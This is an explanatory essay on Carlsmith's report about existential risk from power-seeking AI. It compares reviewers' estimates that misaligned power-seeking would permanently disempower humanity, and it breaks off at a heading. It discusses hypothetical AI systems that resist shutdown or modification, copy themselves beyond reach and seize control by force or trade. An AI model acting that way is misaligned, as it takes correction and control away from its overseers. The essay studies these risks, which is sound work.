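# How likely is AI power-seeking to end in humanity's disempowerment? Carlsmith's 40% and his reviewers' estimates

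## The question Carlsmith put to his reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines the possibility that people will build AI systems and permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made it public in April 2021 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in 2022. Its subject is existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Other writers had already argued for worrying that AI could cause such a catastrophe, but Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities together.

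The premises rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that can plan and understands its situation will tend to achieve more of its goal if it has more money and computing capacity, and if nobody can switch it off. So if its goal differs from what its designers wanted, it has a reason to gain power and to resist the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

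### The terms

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

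Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than "superintelligence". He warns that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate, and that anyone assigning probabilities should remember this.

Misaligned power-seeking means an AI gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price doesn't count, since it failed through incompetence and its objectives may be fine. If a system running an electrical grid cuts off one town in storms because its objectives are faulty, it is misaligned and may do real harm. But it isn't seeking power unless it also tries to gain more resources or resists attempts to remove it from the grid, and Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems that don't seek power are much less dangerous.

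Carlsmith hopes for correction, in which people notice an AI's misaligned power-seeking and stop it from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. Sometimes this would be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be harder to stop.

### Six premises and their product

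Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070, partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the argument confirmed or refuted. Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
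| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (2021 dollars) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
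| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and by expert opinion. He bases the second mainly on how useful planning and strategic awareness are for work people want done, and leaves 20% for the chance that collections of narrower systems will be enough. He is more torn about the third. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to avoid seeking power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. If the second and third premises hold, he thinks a high-impact failure (the fourth premise) is fairly likely, since people would be building dangerous systems that some of them badly want to use.

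The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises, about 5%, was his headline estimate of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. He would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises, such as power-seeking by a system that falls short of the APS definition. His central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and using high-end figures for every premise raised the product to around 40%.

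Because Carlsmith multiplied his six estimates, changing the fifth changes the final probability in proportion. If his other five numbers stay the same, replacing his 40% with 1% lowers the result to a little over 0.1%, and replacing it with 95% raises it to about 12%. The reviewers' estimates for this premise ranged from under 1% to 95%.

Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into many premises can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a high probability, so adding premises lowers the total. As a partial check, he restated the argument in three premises. The last runs from deployed misaligned systems to existential catastrophe, and he gave it 20%. The matching part of the longer argument multiplies to about 25%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the short version drops the premise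 about incentives, but they are close enough to suggest that his 40% was not just a product of how he divided the argument. He admitted, though, that he had grown used to thinking in the six premises, which makes the check weak.

### What the fifth premise claims

The fifth premise, called the disempowerment step here for short, is a narrower question than how likely AI is to take over the world, because its probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Anyone estimating it has to assume that APS systems exist, that there are strong incentives to use them, that safe ones are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and that misaligned systems have seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who finds the whole story far-fetched can therefore consistently give this step a high probability, if their doubts are about the earlier premises. It can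 also get a low probability from someone who expects terrible accidents with AI but thinks people would recover control after them.

The wording also doesn't specify whether the damage happens before the disempowerment or at the same time. A disaster could be followed by a period of alarm and then a further loss of human control. A sudden takeover would also do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so it would satisfy both premises at once. Carlsmith's comments are mostly about the first scenario.

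The premise and the trillion dollars of damage both concern AI systems in aggregate, so many separate systems could cause the damage between them, and no single one has to dominate. Earlier discussions often assumed a unipolar outcome, in which a single AI comes to dominate everything. Carlsmith argues that humans could lose just as completely in a multipolar world, where many AI systems of comparable power compete and cooperate. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world. If nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and driving most scientific and economic growth, he thinks the human position would be "tenuous" whether or not any one of them was in charge.

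The disempowerment must also be permanent. A loss of control from which people recover does not count, however much harm it does. Carlsmith considers cases short of full disempowerment, in which humans cannot dislodge a misaligned system but reach some compromise and share power with it. He doubts that such arrangements would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have the incentive and opportunities to take more power.

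Carlsmith leaves the question of whether humanity's disempowerment would be bad to the sixth premise. He accepts that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but he objects to having this forced on people by systems they have lost control of.

### Why 40%

The comment attached to the figure is three sentences long, and it pulls in two directions.

Carlsmith argues against a higher number by pointing out that the damage already assumed falls far short of humanity's disempowerment. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, at some $160 billion each. He also lists Chernobyl, at around $770 billion, and Covid-19, which David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. By that estimate, the pandemic did sixteen times the damage the fourth premise requires, and it came nowhere near ending human control. Societies have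 therefore absorbed disasters of this size before. However, these examples compare only the size of the damage. Carlsmith himself distinguishes ordinary accidents from power-seeking ones on the grounds that a disaster like a hurricane passes and does not adapt to the people clearing up after it.

He adds that the gap looks widest if take-off is slow. Take-off is the transition from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. If it takes years, people can respond to increasingly severe failures with product recalls, new laws or bans before the most capable systems arrive.

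The state of the world after a trillion-dollar failure is a reason not to choose a lower number. Carlsmith expects many warning shots before any failure of that size, meaning misaligned power-seeking by comparatively weak systems that people catch and contain. If the failure happens anyway, the response to those warnings was inadequate. The conditions that produced it would also remain: an unsolved technical problem, strong incentives to keep using the systems, and many actors in a position to take the risk. He argues that an adequate response would probably have to change at least one of these. He says of such a world that "things are looking dire." He thought it possible, but far from certain, that people would respond adequately at that point.

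Carlsmith based the 40% only on his judgement that two considerations are close to evenly balanced, with the more hopeful one somewhat stronger. He did not use a model or the frequency of past cases. He asked readers to hold all of his numbers very lightly, and gave them because he thought a rough figure communicates more than a phrase like "significant risk".

### The later revision

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his probability estimates had shifted and that his overall figure was now above 10%. He did not say which premises he had revised. If he revised only the disempowerment step, he would have had to raise it to nearly 80%, but smaller increases across several premises would have the same effect.

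Carlsmith's later statements do not give separate probabilities for the premises either. In March 2023, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023) announced an edition less than half the original length. It quoted a passage from that edition's conclusion that puts the chance that he lives to see humanity permanently disempowered at "greater than 10%", with no breakdown. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023), a blog digest of the shorter edition whose author asked Carlsmith for feedback, also reports only the overall figure. Carlsmith had prepared the shorter edition for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025. The 40% dates from April 2021, and none of these announcements or summaries updates it. Combining it with the newer overall figure mixes estimates Carlsmith made at different times.

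### How the reviews came about

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft, and in December 2021 Carlsmith published the ones that reviewers agreed to make public, with a spreadsheet of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. His page, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), now lists twelve reviews. Four are by philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are AI forecasters, Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had written on economic growth and existential risk. The last two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, are anonymous. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review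 but declined to make it public in this format.

Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews arrived on the page later, in October 2022 and July 2023. Whether Open Philanthropy commissioned Lifland's or he volunteered it is unclear. Carlsmith lists it with the solicited reviews and records the date he added it, with no word on how it came about. (A separate group of 21 superforecasters, people with strong measured records of prediction, answered a very similar survey in 2023.)

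The twelve reviewers are not a sample of expert opinion, and Carlsmith never claimed they were. Garfinkel and Soares had already commented on earlier stages of the work. Carlsmith also noted that the people he talked to most about these questions were heavily selected for being worried about them.

Reviewers filled in a common form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Open Philanthropy told them that short answers were fine and that Carlsmith would see their answers by default, so that he could improve the next version, but that they could send anything private separately. The first question was whether the project made sense. The next ones covered a summary of the argument, anything unclear or unconvincing, and then the definition of an APS system. For the probabilities, Open Philanthropy asked only for "a loose sense" of where reviewers stood on claims it acknowledged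 were imprecise.

Carlsmith refined the question in some of the replies he wrote into the reviews. Garfinkel suggested redefining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would win it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith resisted this in his reply on Open Philanthropy's form. He had deliberately defined "advanced" relative to today's world, to allow for a future in which everyone's defences had improved and APS systems gained little power even when they tried. On Garfinkel's definition, the first premise would already include the ability to take power, which would settle much of what the disempowerment step is meant to estimate.

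Garfinkel's summary of the argument also shows how easy it is to leave out the condition that misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. He went straight from the deployment of these systems to the possibility of permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what he had meant.

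## The estimates side by side

Eleven of the twelve public reviewers gave a probability for the disempowerment step, ranging from far below 1% to 95%. The table lists these in order, with Carlsmith's 40% placed among them and the median answer of the 21 superforecasters in the last row. The reviewers' probabilities and most of their reasons come from the summary Carlsmith published with the reviews. That summary covers the whole argument, so some reviewers' main objection concerns a premise other than disempowerment.

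| Reviewer | Background | Published | Disempowerment step | Main reason or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Philosopher | 2021 | 0.5% | Sceptical of permanent disempowerment |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | 2021 | Far below 1% | Human misuse of AI may provide warning shots and prompt correction |
| Aschenbrenner | Writer on economic growth and existential risk | 2021 | 20% | Rival AI systems and human defences make correction fairly easy |
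| Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 2021 | 30% | Unsure what counts as disempowerment and how it would come about |
| Carlsmith | Author of the argument | 2021 | 40% | The damage falls far short of disempowerment, but a world that let it happen is in serious trouble |
| Levinstein | Philosopher | 2023 | 50% | Wants more attention to the balance of power between safe and misaligned systems |
| Tarsney | Philosopher | 2021 | 50% | Main doubt lies elsewhere: more hopeful about avoiding trillion-dollar failures |
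| Nanda | Researcher on the inner workings of neural networks | 2021 | 64% | Wants warning shots treated as a separate question |
| Wallace | Philosopher | 2021 | 75% | Main doubt lies elsewhere: expects APS systems to arrive later |
| Lifland | AI forecaster | 2022 | 80% | Thinks the argument underrates the danger from many separate actors |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2021 | 90% | Main doubt lies elsewhere: expects warning shots to prevent trillion-dollar failures |
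| Kokotajlo | AI forecaster | 2021 | 95% | Useful warning shots may never come, and the response may be poor anyway |
| Superforecasters | 21 people recruited through Good Judgment | 2023 | 5% (median) | A group median, with no single reason behind it |

### The spread of answers

Seven of the eleven reviewers gave a higher probability than Carlsmith's 40% that a trillion-dollar failure would end in humanity's disempowerment. The median of all eleven estimates is 50%, the same as in December 2021, before Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews.

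Still, 50% describes the group poorly. Only Levinstein and Tarsney chose it. Nobody gave a figure between 1% and 20%, and the other answers are scattered over most of the scale.

Background doesn't predict the estimates well either. The four philosophers' estimates range from 0.5% to 75%. The two anonymous reviewers both work with computers for a living, but their estimates are near opposite ends of the table. Both AI forecasters gave high figures, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

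Some of these estimates are also less certain than they look in a table. On Open Philanthropy's form, Aschenbrenner wrote "20%?" and said that he was less steeped in the AI debate and was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic. Anonymous 2 gave no figure for the third premise, about how much harder safe systems are to build. On the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the same reviewer gave a probability far below 0.1%, where Carlsmith gave 95%. The published summary marks this as a possible misreading. If the reviewer did misread the sixth premise, they may have misread the fifth too, which would leave Thorstad as the only reviewer who clearly put the fifth below 20%.

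Soares is missing from the table because he never estimated this step separately. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5% and called that number much too low. His estimate has three parts, like the short version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and, if they do, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build. Given only those two premises, he gave 95% to deployed misaligned systems causing an existential catastrophe. The three figures multiply to about 77%.

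Soares's last 95% therefore covers the trillion-dollar failure, the disempowerment and the catastrophe together, and should be compared with the 20% that Carlsmith gave the last premise of his short version. If a catastrophe requires all three events, Soares could not consistently have given the disempowerment step less than 95%, because the chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of any one of them. His estimate for that step would have matched or exceeded Kokotajlo's, and including it would raise the median to 57%.

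### What the step does to the total

Carlsmith's other five probabilities multiply to 12.8%. With those held fixed:

- Thorstad's 0.5% gives a total of 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600.
- The superforecasters' 5% gives 0.6%.
- Carlsmith's own 40% gives 5.1%.
- Kokotajlo's 95% gives 12.2%.

Changing this estimate can lower Carlsmith's total much more than it can raise it. He put the step at 40%, so even raising it to 100% would multiply his total by only two and a half, to 12.8%. Thorstad's figure divides the total by eighty. Anyone whose total is much higher than Carlsmith's must also disagree with him about other premises, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do.

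One can also do the reverse, keeping a reviewer's other figures and replacing only their answer on disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40%. The next table shows both substitutions. It leaves out Anonymous 2, who didn't answer every question, and treats the sixth premise as certain for Wallace, who gave no figure for it.

| Reviewer | Disempowerment step | Carlsmith's total with the reviewer's figure | Reviewer's own total | Reviewer's total with Carlsmith's 40% |
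|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.00002% | 0.002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 6.4% | 12% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Nanda | 64% | 8.2% | 9% | 5.6% |
| Wallace | 75% | 9.6% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Lifland | 80% | 10.3% | 30% | 15% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 11.6% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 12.2% | 65% | 18% |

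If all ten reviewers accepted Carlsmith's 40% for this premise, their estimates of the overall risk would still range from 0.002% to 18%. Without Thorstad, who is an outlier on several premises, the range would be 0.5% to 18%. So most of the disagreement about the overall risk comes from the other five premises.

Wallace and Lifland give similar estimates for the disempowerment premise, 75% and 80%, but Wallace's total is 2% and Lifland's is 30%. Wallace gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, against Lifland's 65%. He also thinks it much less likely that safe systems will be far harder to build than dangerous ones (30% against 75%). Together, these two differences account for a factor of about sixteen, nearly the whole gap between their totals. If Wallace used Lifland's 65% for feasibility and changed nothing else, his total would be about 11%.

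Wallace's 2% is thus largely a forecast that the technology will come after Carlsmith's deadline. Wallace is also concerned about the risk. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, name Wallace among the philosophers who signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Anonymous 1 also estimates 2%, but for a different reason. This reviewer thinks humanity would very probably lose control after a trillion-dollar failure, but gives such a failure only a 10% chance. Levinstein and Tarsney both give disempowerment a 50% chance after such a failure, yet their overall estimates are 12% and 3.5%.

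Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gave the third premise only 0.1%. If he replaced his 0.5% for disempowerment with Kokotajlo's 95%, his total would still be only about 0.004%. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also challenges an early step in the argument, the instrumental convergence thesis. This is roughly the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power. He concludes that none of its leading defences establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. That gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would seek power, but it bears less directly on the disempowerment step, which takes power-seeking as given.

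Garfinkel, whose total is 0.4%, wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that the third premise seemed to be his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He gave that premise 15% and Carlsmith gave it 40%, but their estimates for disempowerment differ by only ten points. Using Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment would barely change Garfinkel's total.

Seven of the eleven reviewers who gave an estimate for this step put the chance of disempowerment above Carlsmith's 40%, but seven of all twelve reviewers put the overall risk below his 5%.

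### How much weight the group can bear

Carlsmith gave a wide range around his 5% estimate. His high-end figures gave a total of about 40%, and the form that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers reports a low-end total of about 0.1%. Eight of the twelve reviewers' totals fall inside that range. Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's are below it, and Kokotajlo's and Soares's are above it.

Eleven answers would be weak survey evidence even if Open Philanthropy had drawn the reviewers at random from a large group of informed people. The third-lowest answer is 20% and the third-highest is 80%. The larger group's median would fall outside that range only if two or fewer of the eleven answers fell on one side of the median. The chance of that is about 6.5%, the same as getting at most two heads or at most two tails in eleven coin tosses. Roughly speaking, a random sample with these answers would put the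 larger group's median between 20% and 80%.

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and the published estimates come only from those who agreed to publish, so they are not a random sample. Asking more people in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting for how they were selected. The reviews also span about two years, during which Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate from 5% to above 10%, so the earlier reviewers might have changed their minds too.

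The reviewers worked through the same six premises as Carlsmith, and some suspected that the format lowered their estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland criticizes Carlsmith for framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this framing may systematically push Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards estimates that are too low.

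Two reviewers with very different views got a lower risk from multiplying their probabilities than they expected or believed. Garfinkel said afterwards that his 0.4% had surprised him a little, and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased the result downwards. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. If the format does bias estimates downwards, it could have lowered the answers on disempowerment too, and taking the median across reviewers would not correct for that.

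## What counts as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity

Two reviewers could expect the same events after a trillion-dollar failure and still give different probabilities for the disempowerment step if they disagree about which outcomes it covers. In a footnote to his estimates, Carlsmith warned that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though he thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous.

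Garfinkel also found "permanent disempowerment" unclear. On Open Philanthropy's form, he named it as the part of the argument where more clarity would help most, since it is the event Carlsmith is trying to predict. He had trouble picturing such a world, how AI systems would exert power in it, and how it would come about, which was part of why he found it hard to assign a probability at all.

### Which worlds qualify

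Garfinkel was sure that humanity would be disempowered if AI systems killed everyone, or if a government made up entirely of AI systems ignored people's wishes and imprisoned or severely persecuted them. Carlsmith replied that these outcomes were close to what he mostly imagined. He also included worlds where people aren't persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on the cosmic scales he thinks would otherwise be possible.

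One of Garfinkel's harder cases was the world of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future dominated by "ems", software emulations of human brains. Garfinkel asked whether humanity would count as disempowered if developers had made the ems by training AI to imitate people very closely. Carlsmith said it depended on whether the ems were human, and he tends to count literal emulations of people as human for this purpose. If the ems weren't human, the answer would depend on how far people had intended them to take over.

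Another case was an AI that acts as if it cares about human welfare and inequality but resists shutdown or modification more than people would like. Garfinkel compared it to a dictator who is benign in most ways but committed to staying in power. He wasn't sure this was disempowerment if the typical person kept about as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wasn't the relevant kind of disempowerment, as long as humans were "still free to direct tons of resources" as they wished.

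This answer is hard to reconcile with another he gave in the same exchange, where he said that if people mess up on AI, humans will have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future compared with what was possible. If humans ended up owning the solar system and misaligned AI systems owned every other star within reach, people could be far richer than anyone alive today and still control a negligible fraction of what they might have had. They would have lost nearly all their power if it is measured by their share of resources, but not if it is measured by the amount they control.

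The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Garfinkel's dictator might disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating anyone.

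Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A reviewer who considers only those forms therefore has reason to give a lower probability than one who includes milder forms, which may also be less disastrous. Thorstad cites Bales's distinctions as a reason to examine the notion of power more carefully, because many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

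Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment had to follow from a single disaster or could happen piece by piece. Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities. In one, some subset of AI systems gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the other, misaligned systems around the world, without coordinating, gain power in different ways within a short period, perhaps less than five years. He was more hopeful that people would notice and stop a slower erosion of their influence.

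### How long the loss must last

Thorstad, who gave this step 0.5%, might doubt that humans would lose power at all, or only that the loss would be permanent. If he doubted only the permanence, he would have to doubt it very strongly. To arrive at 0.5%, someone who gave humans a 40% chance of losing control would have to think that only about one such loss in eighty would be permanent.

Permanence is a demanding condition, though. If people who had lost control had a steady 1% chance of regaining it each year, they would have about a 63% chance of recovering within a century and more than 99% within five centuries. A loss is likely to be permanent only if the yearly chance of recovery falls quickly towards zero.

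Extinction would end human influence at once. If people survived, the AI systems would have to be able to run their own power stations, factories and computers, or people could regain influence by refusing to work. Disempowerment would be permanent only if the systems also kept seeking control and no later AI gave it back. Carlsmith's list of possible routes to power includes some that would help AI systems keep control, such as automated infrastructure, constant surveillance and the confinement of humans. He also notes that humans have an advantage because they built the world's infrastructure mainly for their own use.

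Thorstad's 2026 paper questions whether AI systems would try to disempower humanity. He points out that most people seek some money and power, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody wants total and permanent control over humanity. His argument also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems that took control would keep wanting it. A system that seized a data centre to finish a particular calculation might have no use for it afterwards, but a system with open-ended goals would have a lasting reason to stop people from taking back control.

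Unless humanity were extinct, nobody could observe at the 2070 deadline that a loss of power was permanent. Anyone judging the outcome would still have to forecast whether people could recover.

### Power that people give away

Levinstein, who gave disempowerment 50%, wanted more attention to the possibility that people voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Some handovers clearly fall outside Carlsmith's premise, because it covers only misaligned power-seeking. If people understood what they were doing and voted to give a trustworthy AI authority over their government, that wouldn't count. A human dictator who used obedient AI to subdue everyone else wouldn't count either, since the AI would be doing what its user intended.

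A system that gains power by being useful is harder to classify. Carlsmith writes that a misaligned system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. In his replies to Aschenbrenner on Open Philanthropy's form, he gives the example of superintelligent chimpanzees who do extremely useful work for people when given the right incentives, but want food and entertainment for themselves. They might gain a great deal of power without deceiving anyone. They would be so profitable that some people would use them even knowing they would seek power in some circumstances.

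Every transfer of power might be voluntary even though humanity never agreed to the overall result, because each seller is paid while everyone bears the loss of human control. Carlsmith calls one version an edge case for his definition. In it, people and ems make mutually beneficial trades until the ems are in charge, although most people wouldn't have wanted this on reflection. This wouldn't count as disempowerment if the term requires force or deception, but it would if the test is whether humanity would have agreed to the whole process. Carlsmith said that cases like this could well matter in practice. A reviewer who thinks they are the most likely route to AI control could give a high or a low probability of disempowerment, depending on the definition.

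Tarsney raised a different possibility, that humans should have given the AI systems power but refused. If the systems then took it, this would still be disempowerment, because people didn't choose it. But the possibility affects whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, to which Tarsney gave a probability of 80%.

### Sharing power

Carlsmith's premise requires nearly all of humanity to lose power, but he doesn't say how much power people could keep and still count as disempowered. In his examples of people sharing power with a misaligned system, correcting the system has become impossible or would do too much damage. The system might have made so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. It might control weapons powerful enough to make continued fighting extremely destructive. People might then reach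 an agreement with it, or confine it to a limited domain.

Carlsmith doubts that such arrangements would last because a system with long-term goals would keep trying to gain power. That reason is weaker for systems that care only about the near future or want something people can easily provide. He also allows more room for compromise in his replies to Aschenbrenner. If many AI systems exist and progress is slower, he expects complicated bargaining and trade between humans and misaligned systems that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, which he finds somewhat comforting. He would be less comfortable if the systems were much stronger than people, because he thinks it would then be unwise to depend on their having strategic reasons to be nice.

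If people shared power with AI systems in 2070 but lost it in 2090, the premise would be false as written, because its deadline is 2070. A reviewer who expected the power-sharing agreement to fail might still count humanity as disempowered from the day it was signed.

### Takeover by a subtly misaligned AI

Aschenbrenner thinks a successful takeover would probably not be very bad. If an AI had terrible objectives, people would try hard to stop it and would probably succeed. The systems they let take over would therefore tend to be only subtly misaligned, with goals close enough to human ones that people weren't very worried.

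Aschenbrenner's example is an AI that maximises GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. It understands what GDP is meant to measure, so it doesn't falsify the statistics. People become richer and most things go well, but the AI might neglect opera because it undervalues culture. He compares this to a disliked political party coming to power. He thinks society already pursues something like GDP, and that the AI might do better than people would, for instance by making them more likely to settle in space.

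The first part of his argument is about selection, and its strength depends on how well people can stop dangerous systems. Suppose half of all misaligned systems are subtly misaligned and half badly. If people fail to stop 80% of the subtly misaligned systems but only 20% of the badly misaligned ones, then subtly misaligned systems carry out 80% of successful takeovers. If people instead fail to stop 70% of the badly misaligned ones, that share falls to about 53%.

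Carlsmith's reply concerns this second possibility. He thinks that in most worlds where the earlier premises hold and humanity loses power, people would have wanted to prevent it but been unable to. If so, a successful takeover is weak evidence that the AI was nearly aligned.

He also doubts that "subtly misaligned" AI would lead to a good future. GDP and human welfare are fairly well correlated today, but he expects the correlation to break if a powerful system maximises GDP. He thinks only a small range of values would produce a good world if pursued to extremes, an idea known as value fragility. On this view, even an AI with no malice would lead to a bad future if its goals were unrelated to what people ultimately care about. Carlsmith acknowledges important open questions about value fragility, including some raised by Aschenbrenner's point that humans aren't very aligned with one another.

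Aschenbrenner is also optimistic because AI might have better values than people do. Evolution was a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he asks why training an AI couldn't do the same. Carlsmith doesn't think a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with anything like human morality, and he doesn't expect greater intelligence to lead all minds to the same values. He grants that someone pessimistic enough about humanity's own future would see less to lose.

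### Three outcomes under two definitions

Aschenbrenner's optimism could lower either of the last two premises. If a harmless takeover doesn't count as disempowerment, it lowers the fifth. If it does count, it lowers the sixth, which asks whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Three imagined outcomes show the effect:

- **The guardian.** An AI that nobody can switch off has the final say over government, but people live freely and control large resources.
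- **The sale.** Misaligned systems acquire nearly all wealth through voluntary trades, and most people would have rejected the result if anyone had asked them.
- **The reserve.** AI systems seize control by force. They keep people fed and healthy but let them decide nothing beyond a small territory.

All three are assumed to be permanent. A strict definition of disempowerment might require people to lose nearly all their resources and influence against their will. A loose one might require only that misaligned systems have the final say over humanity's future. The probabilities in the table are invented. Those in the first column of probabilities apply only if a trillion-dollar failure has already happened.

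| Outcome | Strict definition | Loose definition | Chance of this outcome | Chance that it would be an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Doesn't count | Counts | 15% | 20% |
| Sale | Doesn't count | Counts | 10% | 50% |
| Reserve | Counts | Counts | 25% | 100% |

Under the strict definition, someone with these beliefs would give the fifth premise 25% and the sixth 100%, for a product of 25%. Under the loose definition, they would give the fifth 50% and the sixth 66%, for a product of 33%. The eight-point difference comes from guardians and sales that turn out to be catastrophes, which the strict definition leaves out of the argument.

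Carlsmith's answers are closer to the strict definition. He would probably count the reserve but not the guardian, and the sale resembles his edge case. A reviewer who shared all his expectations but used the loose definition could give a figure well above his 40%.

Aschenbrenner's 20% for the fifth premise mostly covers catastrophic disempowerment, and he says he would have put the sixth premise below 50% if he had included subtler cases in the fifth. He may therefore have lowered his estimate twice for harmless takeovers, first by leaving most of them out of the 20% and then by giving catastrophe only 50%. Removing the second reduction entirely would double his overall risk from 0.5% to about 1%. The right correction may be smaller, or zero, because some or all of that reduction may reflect his separate hope that AI would have better values than humans.

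Multiplying each reviewer's answers to the last two premises roughly allows for these differences, since a harmless takeover lowers the product whichever premise a reviewer puts it under. The product is 38% for Carlsmith, 10% for Aschenbrenner, 22.5% for Garfinkel, 45% for Levinstein and 76% for Lifland. Thorstad is still at about 0.5% and Kokotajlo at 93%, so different views about which takeovers are harmless explain little of the spread. Multiplying doesn't correct for a reviewer who leaves out a harmful outcome, such as a bad sale, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Thorstad and Kokotajlo.

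In his summary, Carlsmith suspects that Anonymous 2 misread the questions in a more basic way. Taken literally, this reviewer's figure for the sixth premise means that humanity's permanent disempowerment would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer may instead have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe without assuming the earlier premises. If they did the same for the fifth premise, their figure of far below 1% isn't an estimate of how likely disempowerment would be after a trillion-dollar failure.

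## How the earlier premises change the estimate

The condition that Anonymous 2 may have overlooked makes a large difference to the estimate. If people are good at correction, they will stop most misaligned systems long before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. A failure of that size is therefore evidence that they aren't good at it, and estimates of the disempowerment step have to take this into account. Similarly, a town with a good fire brigade seldom loses a whole street, so losing one is a reason to doubt the brigade and worry about the next street.

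### A worked example

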